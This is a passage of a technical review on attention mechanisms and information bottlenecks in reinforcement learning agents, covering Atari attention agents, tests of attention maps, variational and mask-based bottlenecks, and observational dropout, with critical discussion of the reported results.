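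The blur gets worse as attention spreads. With equal weights on all 540 cells, an enemy in one cell would contribute only 0.19% of the answer. Spreading attention evenly would therefore not restore the full view, because the sum would still merge all the cells into one. A reviewer overlooked this in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), arguing that the agent should always do at least as well as agents without attention because it could spread its attention evenly.

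The agent can also avoid some of the blur if its vision core writes information about the ball into one channel and about the paddle into another, with zeros elsewhere. Mott and colleagues point out that a broad query can then return both without mixing them. In frames from Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, they found that some of the four queries had sharply peaked weights while others were more spread out. A broad patch on an attention map may therefore carry quite specific information.

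### Asking "what" and asking "where"

Eight of the 72 numbers in a query are matched against a cell's content, and the other 64 against its position label. The cell's score is the sum of the two parts, so a query can favour an object, a place, or a mixture. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

| Cell | "What" score | "Where" score | Weight, "what" only | Weight, "where" only | Weight, both |
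|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost, top left | 3 | 2 | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.935 |
| Ghost, bottom right | 3 | −2 | 0.476 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Empty, top left | 0 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.491 | 0.047 |
| Empty, bottom right | 0 | −2 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

A pure "what" query finds ghosts anywhere on the screen, and the position part of the answer gives their location. If there are two ghosts, though, that part is a blend of their positions. A pure "where" query picks out a region, and the content part of the answer shows what is there. The mixed query singles out the ghost in the top left.

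Mott and colleagues coloured the trained agent's attention maps by whether "what" or "where" contributed more to the attention score. In the racing game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon with a mixture of both, then changed to mostly "what" once it was tracking a car. Another was mostly "where" and attended to the road just ahead of the player's car. A third was mostly "what" and followed the player's car and the score display.

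### Scores on 57 games

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games. They compared these agents with two baselines that had no attention bottleneck, a feedforward agent without memory and an agent with an LSTM. On the human-normalised scale, 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |
| Feedforward baseline | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
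| LSTM baseline | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |

Game by game, the attention agent's lead over the feedforward baseline disappears. It scored higher in 26 games, lower in 26, and the same in five. Some of its failures were severe:

| Game | Attention | Feedforward | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 2.1% | 151.9% | 216.2% |
| Chopper Command | 12.3% | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% |
| James Bond | 319.7% | 845.9% | 5,819.2% |
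| Kangaroo | 0.6% | 178.9% | 174.1% |
| Tennis | 0.7% | 307.4% | 153.5% |

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the learned attention indicated why the agent failed in games such as Chopper Command and James Bond. The paper offers no explanation, which is an awkward omission because the agent's main selling point is that people can see what it is doing.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck. Both baselines use a deeper convolutional network than the attention agent and lack its convolutional LSTM, so any difference in scores could come from the vision network. The LSTM baseline also scored below 10% in 20 games, including 2.0% in Pong, where the feedforward baseline reached 118.1% with the same vision network. The LSTM baseline probably failed to learn those games at all, so its median is weak evidence about attention or memory.

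Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of summing over space in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019). Their agent has no memory, and the image alone determines its attention weights. They trained it on six games with and without the sum, using the same convolutional layers and five training runs each. The sum lowered the average score in all six games, from 5,094 to 1,917 in Enduro and from 624 to 520 in Breakout. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that the agent lost track of where objects were, but did not test whether a spatial basis would fix this. The sum also shrinks the next layer, which cut the whole network from 1.84 million parameters to 0.26 million and may account for some of the drop in scores.

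Their experiments also help explain why the 2015 agent failed in Breakout, where it scored 11. They built a version of that agent without the LSTM that still summed over space and had no position labels. It scored 601, against 618 for an ordinary convolutional network, so the sum alone is unlikely to explain the 2015 agent's low score. The LSTM and the shorter training, with a tenth as many steps, are more plausible causes.

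### Do the agent's own queries help?

Mott and colleagues ran a cleaner test of where the queries should come from by training two modified agents that were otherwise identical to the original. One had four queries that were learned during training and then stayed the same in every frame, which resembles the attention in *Multi-focus Attention Network for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The other had no queries and weighted each cell by the length of its key (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). In both agents, the vision core alone determines which parts of the frame receive weight, so the input drives the selection.

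| Game | State-driven queries | Fixed queries | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |
| Median, as reported | 541.1% | 274.7% | 274.5% |

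The medians are a poor summary, because for both modified agents the median is the Enduro score, and all three agents tied in that game. The individual games are stronger evidence, since the state-driven agent scored between about 1.5 and 6 times as high as the other agents in five of the seven. This fits the idea that the relevant part of the screen depends on what the agent is doing. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, the player needs to check the corridor it is about to enter.

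Seaquest was the exception. Mott and colleagues attribute this to its enemies appearing in a very specific pattern, so that the game needs little sequential decision-making, but that would not explain why the key-length agent, which is also driven by the input, did almost as badly as the state-driven one. A failed training run is at least as likely an explanation. The state-driven agent scored 546.5% in Seaquest in the main comparison and 28.2% here, and the table has only one score for each agent and game. With that much variation between runs, the smaller gaps in the other games are uncertain too.

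The reviewer who asked about the failures also pointed out that state-driven queries differ from fixed ones both in drawing on the agent's memory of the game and in changing over time. To separate these effects, the reviewer suggested testing an agent whose attention changes with the time step but ignores what has happened in the game. If it did as well as the original, the benefit would come from varying attention over time, with little contribution from memory.

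### Scanning and trip-wires

Mott and colleagues drew the attention maps over the screen and watched the trained agents play. The bright areas usually covered the player, enemies, power-ups and the score. Two less obvious patterns appeared in several games.

In maze games such as Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the bright area moved along possible routes ahead of the player. When the bright area reached a ghost, a different route lit up or the player turned another way. The team calls this forward planning or scanning.

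In games with balls or projectiles, the agent kept its attention on a spot that an object would have to cross, which the team calls a trip-wire. In Space Invaders, the agent placed one on each side of its ship, and when a bullet crossed either one, the ship moved the other way. In Breakout, the agent first spread its attention around the ball, then narrowed it to a point on the ball's path. Once the ball passed that point, the paddle moved to meet it.

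These patterns are useful hypotheses about how the agent plays, but they come from watching recordings. A bright area that precedes a turn may be part of the decision, or it may follow from a decision the LSTM has already made, since the LSTM produces the queries. To tell which, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

### Testing the maps by intervention

In one such test, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the Seaquest image. It came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in the real game. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the pixels, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. The fish's pixels evidently affected the agent's actions, so it was not replaying a memorised sequence.

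Echchahed and Castro credit the 2019 agent with better generalisation to unseen game configurations, but this test is weak evidence for this. It put a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, in one game, and the paper doesn't report whether the baselines would also have fired at the fish. The test also doesn't show that the attention map captures everything the agent used.

The team also tested whether the dark areas of the maps matter. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and let the same trained agents play 15 times with the cut and 15 times without it. The scores with the cut, as a percentage of those without it, were:

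| Game | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

None of these differs clearly from 100%, though the margins are wide enough that a moderate loss is possible. The test addresses the main worry about soft attention, that many tiny weights could together carry a lot of information. If one cell had a weight of 0.5 and the other 539 shared the rest equally, the cut would remove half the total weight. But the cut removes nothing from a map in which all the weights are similar, so the test is least informative for the broad queries.

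The cut also can't show which bright cells drove an action or what information they carried. Neighbouring cells share some information, as in any feature map, and the convolutional LSTM passes more between them at every step. A bright cell can therefore contain information from a dark part of the frame or from an earlier frame.

The last test compared attention maps with saliency maps, which show how much each part of the input affects the output. Mott and colleagues blurred the frame slightly around one point, measured how much the policy changed, and repeated this for every point:

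S(i,j) = ½ ‖ π(X′_i,j) − π(X) ‖²

Here π(X) is the list of action probabilities for the original frame, and π(X′_i,j) is the list after blurring the frame around the point (i,j). They made a second map for the value estimate in the same way.

In the Ms. Pac-Man example, blurring the area close to the player had the most effect on the agent's actions, and one of the four queries attended to that same area. Blurring points further along the corridors, where a different query attended, changed the value estimate, which is the agent's forecast of its future reward. This is causal evidence that both areas affect the agent's outputs. It also limits what can be said about planning, because the query that attended furthest ahead mainly affected the value estimate, which the agent does not use to choose its moves.

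The agreement between the two kinds of map was judged by eye on selected frames, and their overlap was not measured. The maps can also differ for good reason. Blurring an empty spot changes almost nothing, so a saliency map would miss a trip-wire that no bullet has crossed yet, while the attention map shows it. Mott and colleagues list this insensitivity to absent objects as a weakness of saliency maps.

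### Later soft-attention agents

Other designs changed what the agent attends to or how the map relates to the screen. In *Attention or memory?*, Bramlage and Cortese (2020) applied self-attention to semantic features of the game's state. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) re-examined the 2019 agent's maps and found that the highlights were often displaced from the objects. In Space Invaders, one query's highlights lay above and to the left of the enemies, and another's below and to the left.

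Pham and Cangelosi trace the problem to the convolutional layers. Neighbouring cells cover overlapping areas of the screen, so one object can appear in several cells. Stretching the small grid to screen size also shifts the highlights slightly. In some games, including Boxing and Crazy Climber, they couldn't connect the maps to the action at all. The 2019 agent had scored 743.6% and 643.9% in those two games, so it was evidently getting the information it needed to play them.

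Their own agent computes attention over non-overlapping cells and produces one map instead of four. They report clear, well-placed maps in all 57 games, again judged by eye. But the attention only multiplies each cell by its weight, and the whole grid goes on to the next layers. Without the 2019 design's compression, there is no guarantee that everything the policy learns from a frame passes through a few summary vectors.

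## Making the agent pay for information

The patch-selecting agent of 2020 passes 20 numbers per frame and the Atari agent of 2019 passes 736, because their designers chose those sizes. A designer can also leave the size open and subtract a small penalty from the agent's training objective for every bit that passes through the bottleneck. A bit is then worth keeping only if it adds more reward than the penalty takes away.

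### From a price to a formula

With S for the observation and Z for the code that passes the bottleneck, training tries to maximise

J = E[reward] − β · I(Z;S)

where E stands for an average and β is the price per unit of information. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at this from a fixed budget. They ask for the highest reward with I(Z;S) below some limit, then turn the limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way of replacing a constraint with a cost. A tighter budget corresponds to a higher β.

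The code has to be noisy for the price to work. If the encoder produced exact numbers, a single number with enough decimals could describe the whole frame. The encoder therefore produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the network draws the number at random:

z = μ(s) + σ(s) · ε

Here ε is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All the randomness is in ε, so backpropagation can train μ and σ as usual.

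The information in the code is

I(Z;S) = E_s[ KL( p(z|s) ‖ p(z) ) ]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, p(z|s) is the distribution of codes z for one observation s, and p(z) is the distribution of codes over all observations. If every observation produces the same distribution of codes, the two match, so the divergence is zero and the code carries no information about the observation.

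Computing p(z) would require averaging over every observation the agent could meet. The variational bottleneck replaces it with a fixed distribution q(z), called the prior, which is usually the standard normal. The effect of the swap is easy to state exactly:

E_s[ KL( p(z|s) ‖ q(z) ) ] = I(Z;S) + KL( p(z) ‖ q(z) )

The last term is never negative, so the left side is never smaller than the true information. The agent may pay for more than the code carries, but never for less. Training therefore maximises

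E[reward] − β · E_s[ KL( p(z|s) ‖ q(z) ) ]

which is a lower bound on J.

### What one number costs

For one number in the code and a standard normal prior, the cost is

KL = ½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this gives ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats, or about 1.18 bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Mean | Standard deviation | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
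|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.308 | 3.33 |

The penalty is zero only when the code is pure noise. It grows when the mean moves away from zero or the noise shrinks, the two ways to make codes for different observations easier to tell apart.

The penalty exceeds the information carried here too. Suppose frames with the ball on the left get a mean of 1 and frames with the ball on the right get −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is 1.18 bits per frame, although the ball's side carries at most one bit. If every frame had a mean of 1, the code would carry no information, but the penalty would still be 1.18 bits. Training tends to remove this second kind of excess, because moving all the means to zero lowers the penalty without losing any reward.

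The number in the example lowers the objective by 0.041 at β = 0.05 and by 0.00008 at β = 0.0001. This penalty also varies between observations, because the encoder can send almost nothing while the agent crosses an empty room and a detailed code when it reaches a junction, which a fixed capacity doesn't allow.

### Charging for the whole observation

Lu and colleagues tested the information penalty in small grid mazes. They trained an agent on three random mazes, then continued training on a fourth and measured how fast the agent learned it.

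| β | Speed of learning the new maze |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Reached a mean reward of 0.9 about twice as fast as the agent with β = 0 |
| 0.0001 | Close to the agent with β = 0 |
| 0, with an exact code | Baseline |

The agent with β = 0.0001 also had a noisy encoder, but its information penalty was negligible and it gained almost nothing. The benefit therefore seems to come from the penalty. The improvement was in relearning speed, though, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the agent could have solved the fourth maze without further training.

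If the penalty on information is high from the start, the policy can't learn. The agent has not yet discovered which information earns reward, so the easiest way to improve the objective is to send nothing. Lu and colleagues begin with an exact code and raise the penalty weight β gradually, which they call annealing. By the time β is high, the encoder has already learned what is useful and only has to drop the rest.

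They also used CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained the agent on pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and tested it on lengths from 0.1 to 1.7. The agent without a bottleneck failed on unseen lengths, while the agent with one succeeded on almost every combination of pole length and push force. As the penalty weight β rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, the agent with the bottleneck succeeded in more of 20 unseen configurations, but above 10⁻⁵ its success fell sharply. Removing information the task needs is one way that too high a variational penalty can lower a robot policy's success.

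The best β for one task is a poor predictor of the best β for another. The β of 0.05 that helped in the mazes is 5,000 times the value at which CartPole performance began to collapse, even though the total reward is up to 200 for a CartPole episode and 0.9 for a near-optimal maze run.

The agent's input in this setup also includes the physical parameters, such as the pole's length. An ordinary network can't be expected to respond sensibly to a length far outside its training range. Some of the CartPole gain may come from the bottleneck blurring that input.

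### Charging only for the goal

The price need not apply to the observation. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *INFOBOT*, give their agent its surroundings for free and charge only for the use it makes of its goal, such as the place it has to reach:

J = E[reward] − β · I(A;G|S)

I(A;G|S) is how much the action A reveals about the goal G to someone who already knows the state S. In a corridor, the agent walks forward regardless of its goal, so the action reveals nothing about the goal. At a T-junction where the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the turn reveals one bit. Penalizing this quantity pushes the agent towards habits that serve most goals, which it abandons only where the goal matters. Goyal and colleagues call these places decision states.

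The penalty for using information about the goal is computed with an encoder that turns the state and the goal into a code Z. The rest of the network chooses the action from the state and Z. The goal can affect the action only through Z, so given the state, the action can't reveal more about the goal than Z does: I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S). As before, a KL penalty towards a standard normal prior limits the larger quantity, I(Z;G|S).

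In one task, the agent starts in the middle of nine connected rooms and must find an object in one of the outer rooms. Agents were trained on small rooms and tested on larger ones. The baseline is A2C, a common reinforcement learning method, with the goal as an extra input.

| Agent | Success, medium rooms | Success, large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A2C with the goal as input | 56% | 36% |
| Same network as InfoBot, β = 0 | 44% | 24% |
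| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The version with β = 0 has the encoder and the code but no penalty for using information. It did worse than plain A2C, so the architecture can't explain InfoBot's lead. The agent learned habits that don't depend on the size of the rooms. Goyal and colleagues found that it kept to the centre of the rooms and went straight from doorway to doorway. In another task, with a chain of rooms, it learned to follow the walls.

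InfoBot gives the full observation to the part of the agent that chooses the action, so it does not narrow the agent's view. It is relevant here because penalising the agent for using information made it learn behaviour that transfers to new settings.

Goyal and colleagues also used the KL term to train a new agent. They froze the trained encoder and gave the new agent a bonus for visiting states where the encoder had used a lot of goal information. The bonus shrank with repeated visits. In chains of five rooms, the new agent succeeded 85% of the time. Agents given a curiosity bonus, which rewards surprising outcomes, succeeded 54% of the time, and those given a bonus based on visit counts alone never succeeded. In chains of three rooms, the other two bonuses did slightly better, at 95% each against 90%.

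### When the noise harms training

The variational bottleneck comes from supervised learning, where the training data stay the same whatever the network does. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so noise in its network also affects the data it learns from. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) identifies where this noise does damage in actor-critic methods, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates future reward.

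While the agent plays, a noisy code can trigger a bad action that ends the episode, so the agent never sees what would have come next. Noise in the critic makes the estimates that guide each update less reliable. Noise also distorts the ratio these methods use to correct for reusing data from a slightly older copy of the policy. This ratio is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If one draw of noise gives an action a probability of 0.3 under the old policy and another gives it 0.6 under the current one, the ratio is 2 even if the network hasn't changed, and the update treats the policy as if it had changed a lot.

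Their remedy, selective noise injection, turns the noise off wherever it does harm. The agent collects data with the mean of the code, and the critic uses the mean as well. The update to the policy mixes two gradients:

G = λ · G(without noise) + (1 − λ) · G(with noise)

The first term is steady, and the second preserves the effect of the bottleneck. At λ = 1 the noise has no effect, and the penalty only penalizes the squared size of the code's numbers. This no longer limits information, because a small exact number can still have many decimal places. In Coinrun, a platform game with generated levels, λ = 0.5 worked better than λ = 1.

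During play, the agent acts on the exact means, without noise. The information penalty shaped the code during training, but the number of bits it penalized does not limit how much information passes during play. Guaranteeing a limit on what the agent can use when it acts would require leaving the noise on.

In the main grid-world test, the agent crosses one to three rooms to reach a goal, and every episode has a new random layout. With the bottleneck and selective noise injection, the agent solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. Every other fully trained agent solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. In Coinrun, Igl and colleagues trained on 500 levels and tested on new ones. Adding dropout or batch normalisation, two common techniques that also inject noise, made a well-tuned baseline worse, while adding the bottleneck with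 selective noise injection improved it. The Coinrun results come from three training runs per method, compared with 30 for the grid world.

A small classification experiment in the same paper bears on why penalizing information use helps. Each input contained two signals that identified the right answer, but only one still did so in the test data. All methods fitted the training data perfectly, but the variational bottleneck relied most on the signal that also worked in the test data, especially when data were scarce. The misleading signal came in several variants, so learning it took more capacity. If the misleading signal instead took the least capacity to learn, the same penalty would push the agent toward it.

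### Theory: how much should pass?

*A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Clauw, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, 2025) studies policies that face new tasks without further training. Its central quantity is excess information, the part of the code that does not help predict the policy's behaviour. The paper proves that this quantity bounds the generalisation error. In the game with a ball and four background colours, a code for the whole screen has two bits of excess information, while a code for only the ball's side has none.

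Under this kind of bound, having little excess information limits how badly the policy can do on new tasks, but having a lot doesn't mean it will do badly. Clauw and colleagues therefore add two diagnostics. The first compares how similar the tasks' best actions, rewards and dynamics are before any encoder exists, because compression can't make one policy fit two tasks that require different actions. The second, Latent-Action Divergence, compares the actions associated with the codes to check whether the encoder has kept the information that transfers.

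In imitation learning, the limit on information can also apply to the expert being copied. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) derives a guarantee for the imitating policy, and this guarantee depends on how much the expert knew about the task while demonstrating it. An expert who lacks that information has to explore first, so the demonstrations include the exploration as well as the solution. The analysis allows for such an expert performing less than optimally.

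Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, asks when the limit should change. Rate-distortion theory is the mathematics of how much error a given degree of compression causes. Rosas multiplies the error by β and leaves the information term alone, so here a small β means strong compression, the reverse of its role above. His main result splits the error in the agent's estimate of future reward into two parts:

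value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error comes from the simplification. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

If γ is 0.9, the learning error is 0.5 and the abstraction error is 0.1, the bound is 6. Further practice can bring the learning error down to 0.1 and the bound to 2, but even perfect learning only lowers it to 1. From that point, letting in extra detail helps more than further practice. Rosas's rule is to start with a coarse description and refine it once the learning error has dropped to the size of the abstraction error.

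This is the opposite of annealing, which starts by giving the agent all the information and then gradually restricts it. Igl and colleagues also favor early compression, because a new agent has seen few situations and can easily learn coincidental patterns from them. But Lu and colleagues found that early compression stops the agent from learning what matters. The experiments use different tasks and different kinds of compression, so it is still unclear which order is better.

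Rosas tested his rule on problems small enough that he could list every state and action. The table gives the share of distinctions that remained when the policy first became optimal.

| Task | States | Actions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 36.8% | 86.4% | 31.8% |
| Taxi (pick up and drop off a passenger) | 66.5% | 23.9% | 15.9% |
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door) | 37.3% | 35.7% | 13.3% |

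So much of each task's description was unnecessary for acting optimally. The tasks have at most about 3,000 state-action pairs, and the rule has not yet been extended to agents that learn from samples.

### Moving the price to the pixels

A bottleneck on a late code leaves all the earlier layers free to process, and overfit, the whole picture. Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, therefore put the price on the input. Their method, called InfoGating, trains a second network that reads the frame x and produces a mask ig(x) with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask blends the frame with random noise ε:

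x_ig = ig(x) · x + (1 − ig(x)) · ε

If a pixel has the value 0.8 and the noise is −0.5, a mask value of 0.9 gives 0.67, close to the original. A mask value of 0.1 gives −0.37, which is nearly all noise.

In the main variant, the mask network and the encoder f together minimise

L = L_task( f(x_ig) ) + λ · ‖ig(x)‖₁

L_task is the error on whatever the encoder is learning, and ‖ig(x)‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values. Training pushes the two networks to reveal as little as possible while keeping the task solvable. The mask hides everything if λ is too high and nothing if it is too low. The penalty counts pixels revealed rather than bits of information, so an uninformative patch of sky adds as much to the loss as a patch of the same size that shows the robot's leg.

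The other variant hides as little as possible while making the task unsolvable. The mask network minimises

L_ig = −L_task( f(x_ig) ) − λ · ‖ig(x)‖₁

while the encoder still minimises L_task. The mask network gains when the encoder fails, but each pixel it hides costs something, so it covers only what the encoder depends on. In practice it hid the robot's body and a little of the surroundings, because an exact silhouette would have given the pose away. A separate encoder, the one the policy uses, trains on the reversed mask and receives just those hidden parts.

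The main experiment used recordings of a simulated two-legged runner with videos playing in the background. The encoder first learned to predict the runner's action from a frame and a later frame. Then Tomar and colleagues froze it and trained a small policy on top to imitate the recorded actions. They tested the policy with the distractions removed, so the background differed from anything in training. These are the scores for recordings of an expert, with three runs each:

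| Encoder | Easy distraction | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 42.6 ± 36.3 | 29.5 ± 31.9 | 2.0 ± 0.6 |
| Random masks | 21.0 ± 15.6 | 7.2 ± 6.1 | 4.2 ± 0.7 |
| Variational bottleneck | 97.1 ± 17.9 | 38.9 ± 16.9 | 34.0 ± 19.4 |
| Reveal least | 176.2 ± 9.1 | 97.0 ± 5.7 | 44.8 ± 18.4 |
| Hide least | 202.3 ± 2.6 | 84.8 ± 41.2 | 4.6 ± 1.7 |

Learned masks clearly beat the variational bottleneck at the easy level, but the other results are less certain. In a second comparison in the same paper, the variational bottleneck scored 86.2 ± 24.8 at the medium level and 11.0 ± 5.2 at the hard one, so its results vary widely between experiments. Tomar and colleagues write that random masks are better than none, but their averages support this for only one of the three sets of recordings. They also acknowledge that the masks do not bring performance up to that of an agent trained without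 distractions, possibly because some background still shows around the edges of the body.

In the default version, the encoder trains on a mixture of masked and unmasked frames, and at test time it reads the full frame. When Tomar and colleagues trained it on masked frames only, the average over the three levels fell from 106 to 49.4, below the 56.6 of the variational bottleneck in the table. In the best version, therefore, the masks teach the encoder to ignore the background during training but do not restrict what the finished policy receives.

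Masks also helped when no artificial distractions were added. In a simulated kitchen full of objects, fine-tuning with InfoGating raised an imitation-trained policy's average success rate over five tasks from 12.8% to 24.1%. The masks hid most of the kitchen but left the gripper and the object it was handling visible.

### The mask also has to generalise

A network trained to hide the background learns from a limited set of backgrounds, so in a new scene it may hide the wrong thing and make even a sound policy fail. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to input masks in general, because the network that produces the mask usually reads the entire frame, and a change anywhere in the frame can alter the mask.

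They put the masks inside a transformer-style policy instead. Each mask value switches one connection between two tokens on or off, and in the first layer it depends only on those two tokens, so a new wall colour in one corner can't directly affect whether the policy connects the player with a coin elsewhere. Later layers compute their masks from what earlier layers let through, so those masks also depend on less of the frame.

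A token can also reach the output indirectly, by way of other tokens. Horsch and colleagues therefore count all open paths from the input to the output and add the penalty

L_mask = (α − share of paths open)²

With the usual target α of 0.05, a policy with 20% of its paths open receives a penalty of 0.0225. A policy with fewer than 5% open is also penalized. The designer thus sets the target capacity, and the policy learns during training which paths to keep open.

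Horsch and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels, and tested on 100 unseen levels, with ten training runs per method. Their policy generalised significantly better overall than a standard convolutional policy and one with a learned input mask. The gain was large in Dodgeball, where the next move depends on a few objects. They describe mazes as the opposite case, because the agent has to take in almost everything.

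### An attention map joined to a compressed code

Compression can also make an attention map more selective. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) uses ChauffeurNet, a driving network from the self-driving car company Waymo. ChauffeurNet predicts where the car should go next, using a drawn overhead view of the scene instead of camera images. The view has separate layers for the lanes, traffic lights, other road users and the planned route. When Kim and Bansal added ordinary soft attention, the attention maps highlighted almost everything that could matter, and the predictions got worse.

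Their solution has two routes. Along the first, convolutional layers turn the whole input into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and attention multiplies each cell by its weight. A small network then processes each weighted cell a_i together with a label v_i for its position, and the results are added up into one vector:

z = Σ_i g( [a_i ; v_i] )

The second route carries dense background information, such as the lane layout, around the bottleneck. Kim and Bansal found that compressing the road layout into z either spread the attention out again or made the driving worse. With the layout available separately, z can mainly encode things like the car ahead.

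Adding up the cells creates the restriction in this design, which has no β. The designers fix the size of z, as in the 2019 Atari agent, and training determines only what z contains.

Kim and Bansal trained the network on about 60 days of recorded driving. They measured the average distance between predicted and recorded positions, and the distance at the last predicted point. Ordinary attention increased both errors compared with the original ChauffeurNet, while the Attentional Bottleneck slightly reduced them. These measures compare predictions with recordings, so they don't show how a car would behave with the network in control.

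They measured how concentrated the maps were by their entropy, −Σ α_i log α_i, where α_i is the weight on cell i. Entropy is 7.8 nats when all 2,500 cells have equal weight and 2.3 when ten cells share all the weight equally. The bottleneck's maps were much sparser than those of ordinary attention, with most weights near zero. The position labels made them sparser still but slightly increased driving errors, which stayed below the original network's.

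Kim and Bansal also edited some scenes. When they removed the vehicles ahead, the attention moved to a stop sign, and when they turned red lights green, it moved to the vehicles ahead. In other scenes, the map did not highlight the oncoming lanes at an intersection. They note that either the network did not attend to those lanes or it did and the map did not show it. The second route makes these explanations hard to tell apart, because nothing the network learns about the road through that route appears on the map.

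## Limits fixed by the designer

Tang, Mott, and Kim and Bansal used training to determine what passed through their bottlenecks. A designer can instead fix much of this before training starts, for example by withholding frames at random, giving the agent a small window onto the screen, deleting everything except detected objects, or blurring the image away from the spot where a person would look. The agent then has to learn to work around the limit, because reward can't change it, even if it hides something important.

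### Withholding whole observations

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, let their agent observe its environment only some of the time. They call the method observational dropout. At each step, the policy receives the real observation with a fixed probability p, the peek probability. Otherwise a second network, the internal model M, supplies a substitute:

õ(t+1) = o(t+1) with probability p

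õ(t+1) = M( õ(t), a(t) ) with probability 1 − p

Here o is the real observation, õ is what the policy receives, and a is the action. The policy gets no signal of whether its input is a real observation or the model's output. Between real observations, the model works from its own previous output, so its errors can accumulate until the next real observation. Real observations arrive every 1/p steps on average, or every 10 steps at p = 10% and every 20 at p = 5%.

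Training adjusts the model and the policy together to increase the reward earned in the real environment, not to make the model's predictions accurate. As with the 2020 patch-selecting agent, training needs only a score for each set of parameters. Suppose a falling ball drifts one column to the right per step, and the last real observation showed it in column 3. Four steps later it is in column 7. A model that repeats its last input still places the ball in column 3, so the policy sends the paddle to the wrong place. A model that adds one column per step lets the policy move the paddle to column 7 and earn the reward. Training therefore favours the second model, even though it never compares the model's output with the hidden frames.

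The policy also has to depend on the model. Freeman and colleagues used small policies without memory, which had no other way to bridge a gap between observations. They tested these policies on a harder version of CartPole, in which the agent observes five numbers and has to swing the pole up before balancing it. The agent still solved the task at p = 10%, and half the time at p = 5%.

To find out what the models had learned, the team trained new policies entirely inside them and then tested these policies on the real task. Models trained with p between about 3% and 5% were the most useful. With more frequent peeks, the original policy could manage without a model, so training never produced a good one. The best models did better in this test than a network of the same size trained to predict the next observation, but they had no advantage over one ten times as wide.

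Even the useful models were wrong in places. In one, the pole came to rest at a slant, and a policy trained in that model could swing the real pole up but not keep it balanced for long. Freeman and colleagues explain that balancing a nearly upright pole is easy, so an occasional real observation is enough. Reward improved the model only for the swing, which is more difficult.

In CarRacing, the agent received each frame as a code of 16 numbers and could still drive around the track with 70% of the frames withheld. The model predicted small movements of the car and some upcoming bends. It also predicted a nonexistent bend until the next real frame arrived.

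To choose p, a designer has to know how quickly the environment changes and how well the last observation and action predict those changes. The tracks in CarRacing are random, so no model can predict a bend before it comes into view. The model's architecture also matters. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a convolutional model with 1,201 parameters reliably led to higher scores than a fully connected one with 10,650, because it applies the same rule at every position.

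Observational dropout limits how often the agent observes, but when it does observe, it sees the whole frame, including any spurious cues.

### A small window that the agent has to move

A designer can also fix the size of the agent's view and let the agent learn where to look. Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, tested this on 26 Atari games. The agent sees a square window 20, 30 or 50 pixels wide, which covers 6%, 13% or 35% of the 84-by-84-pixel screen.

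Looking becomes an action because the agent, like the 2014 glimpse model, makes two choices at every step. A motor action changes the game, and a sensory action places the window at one of 16 positions for the next observation. One image encoder feeds two output layers, whose estimates of future reward add up:

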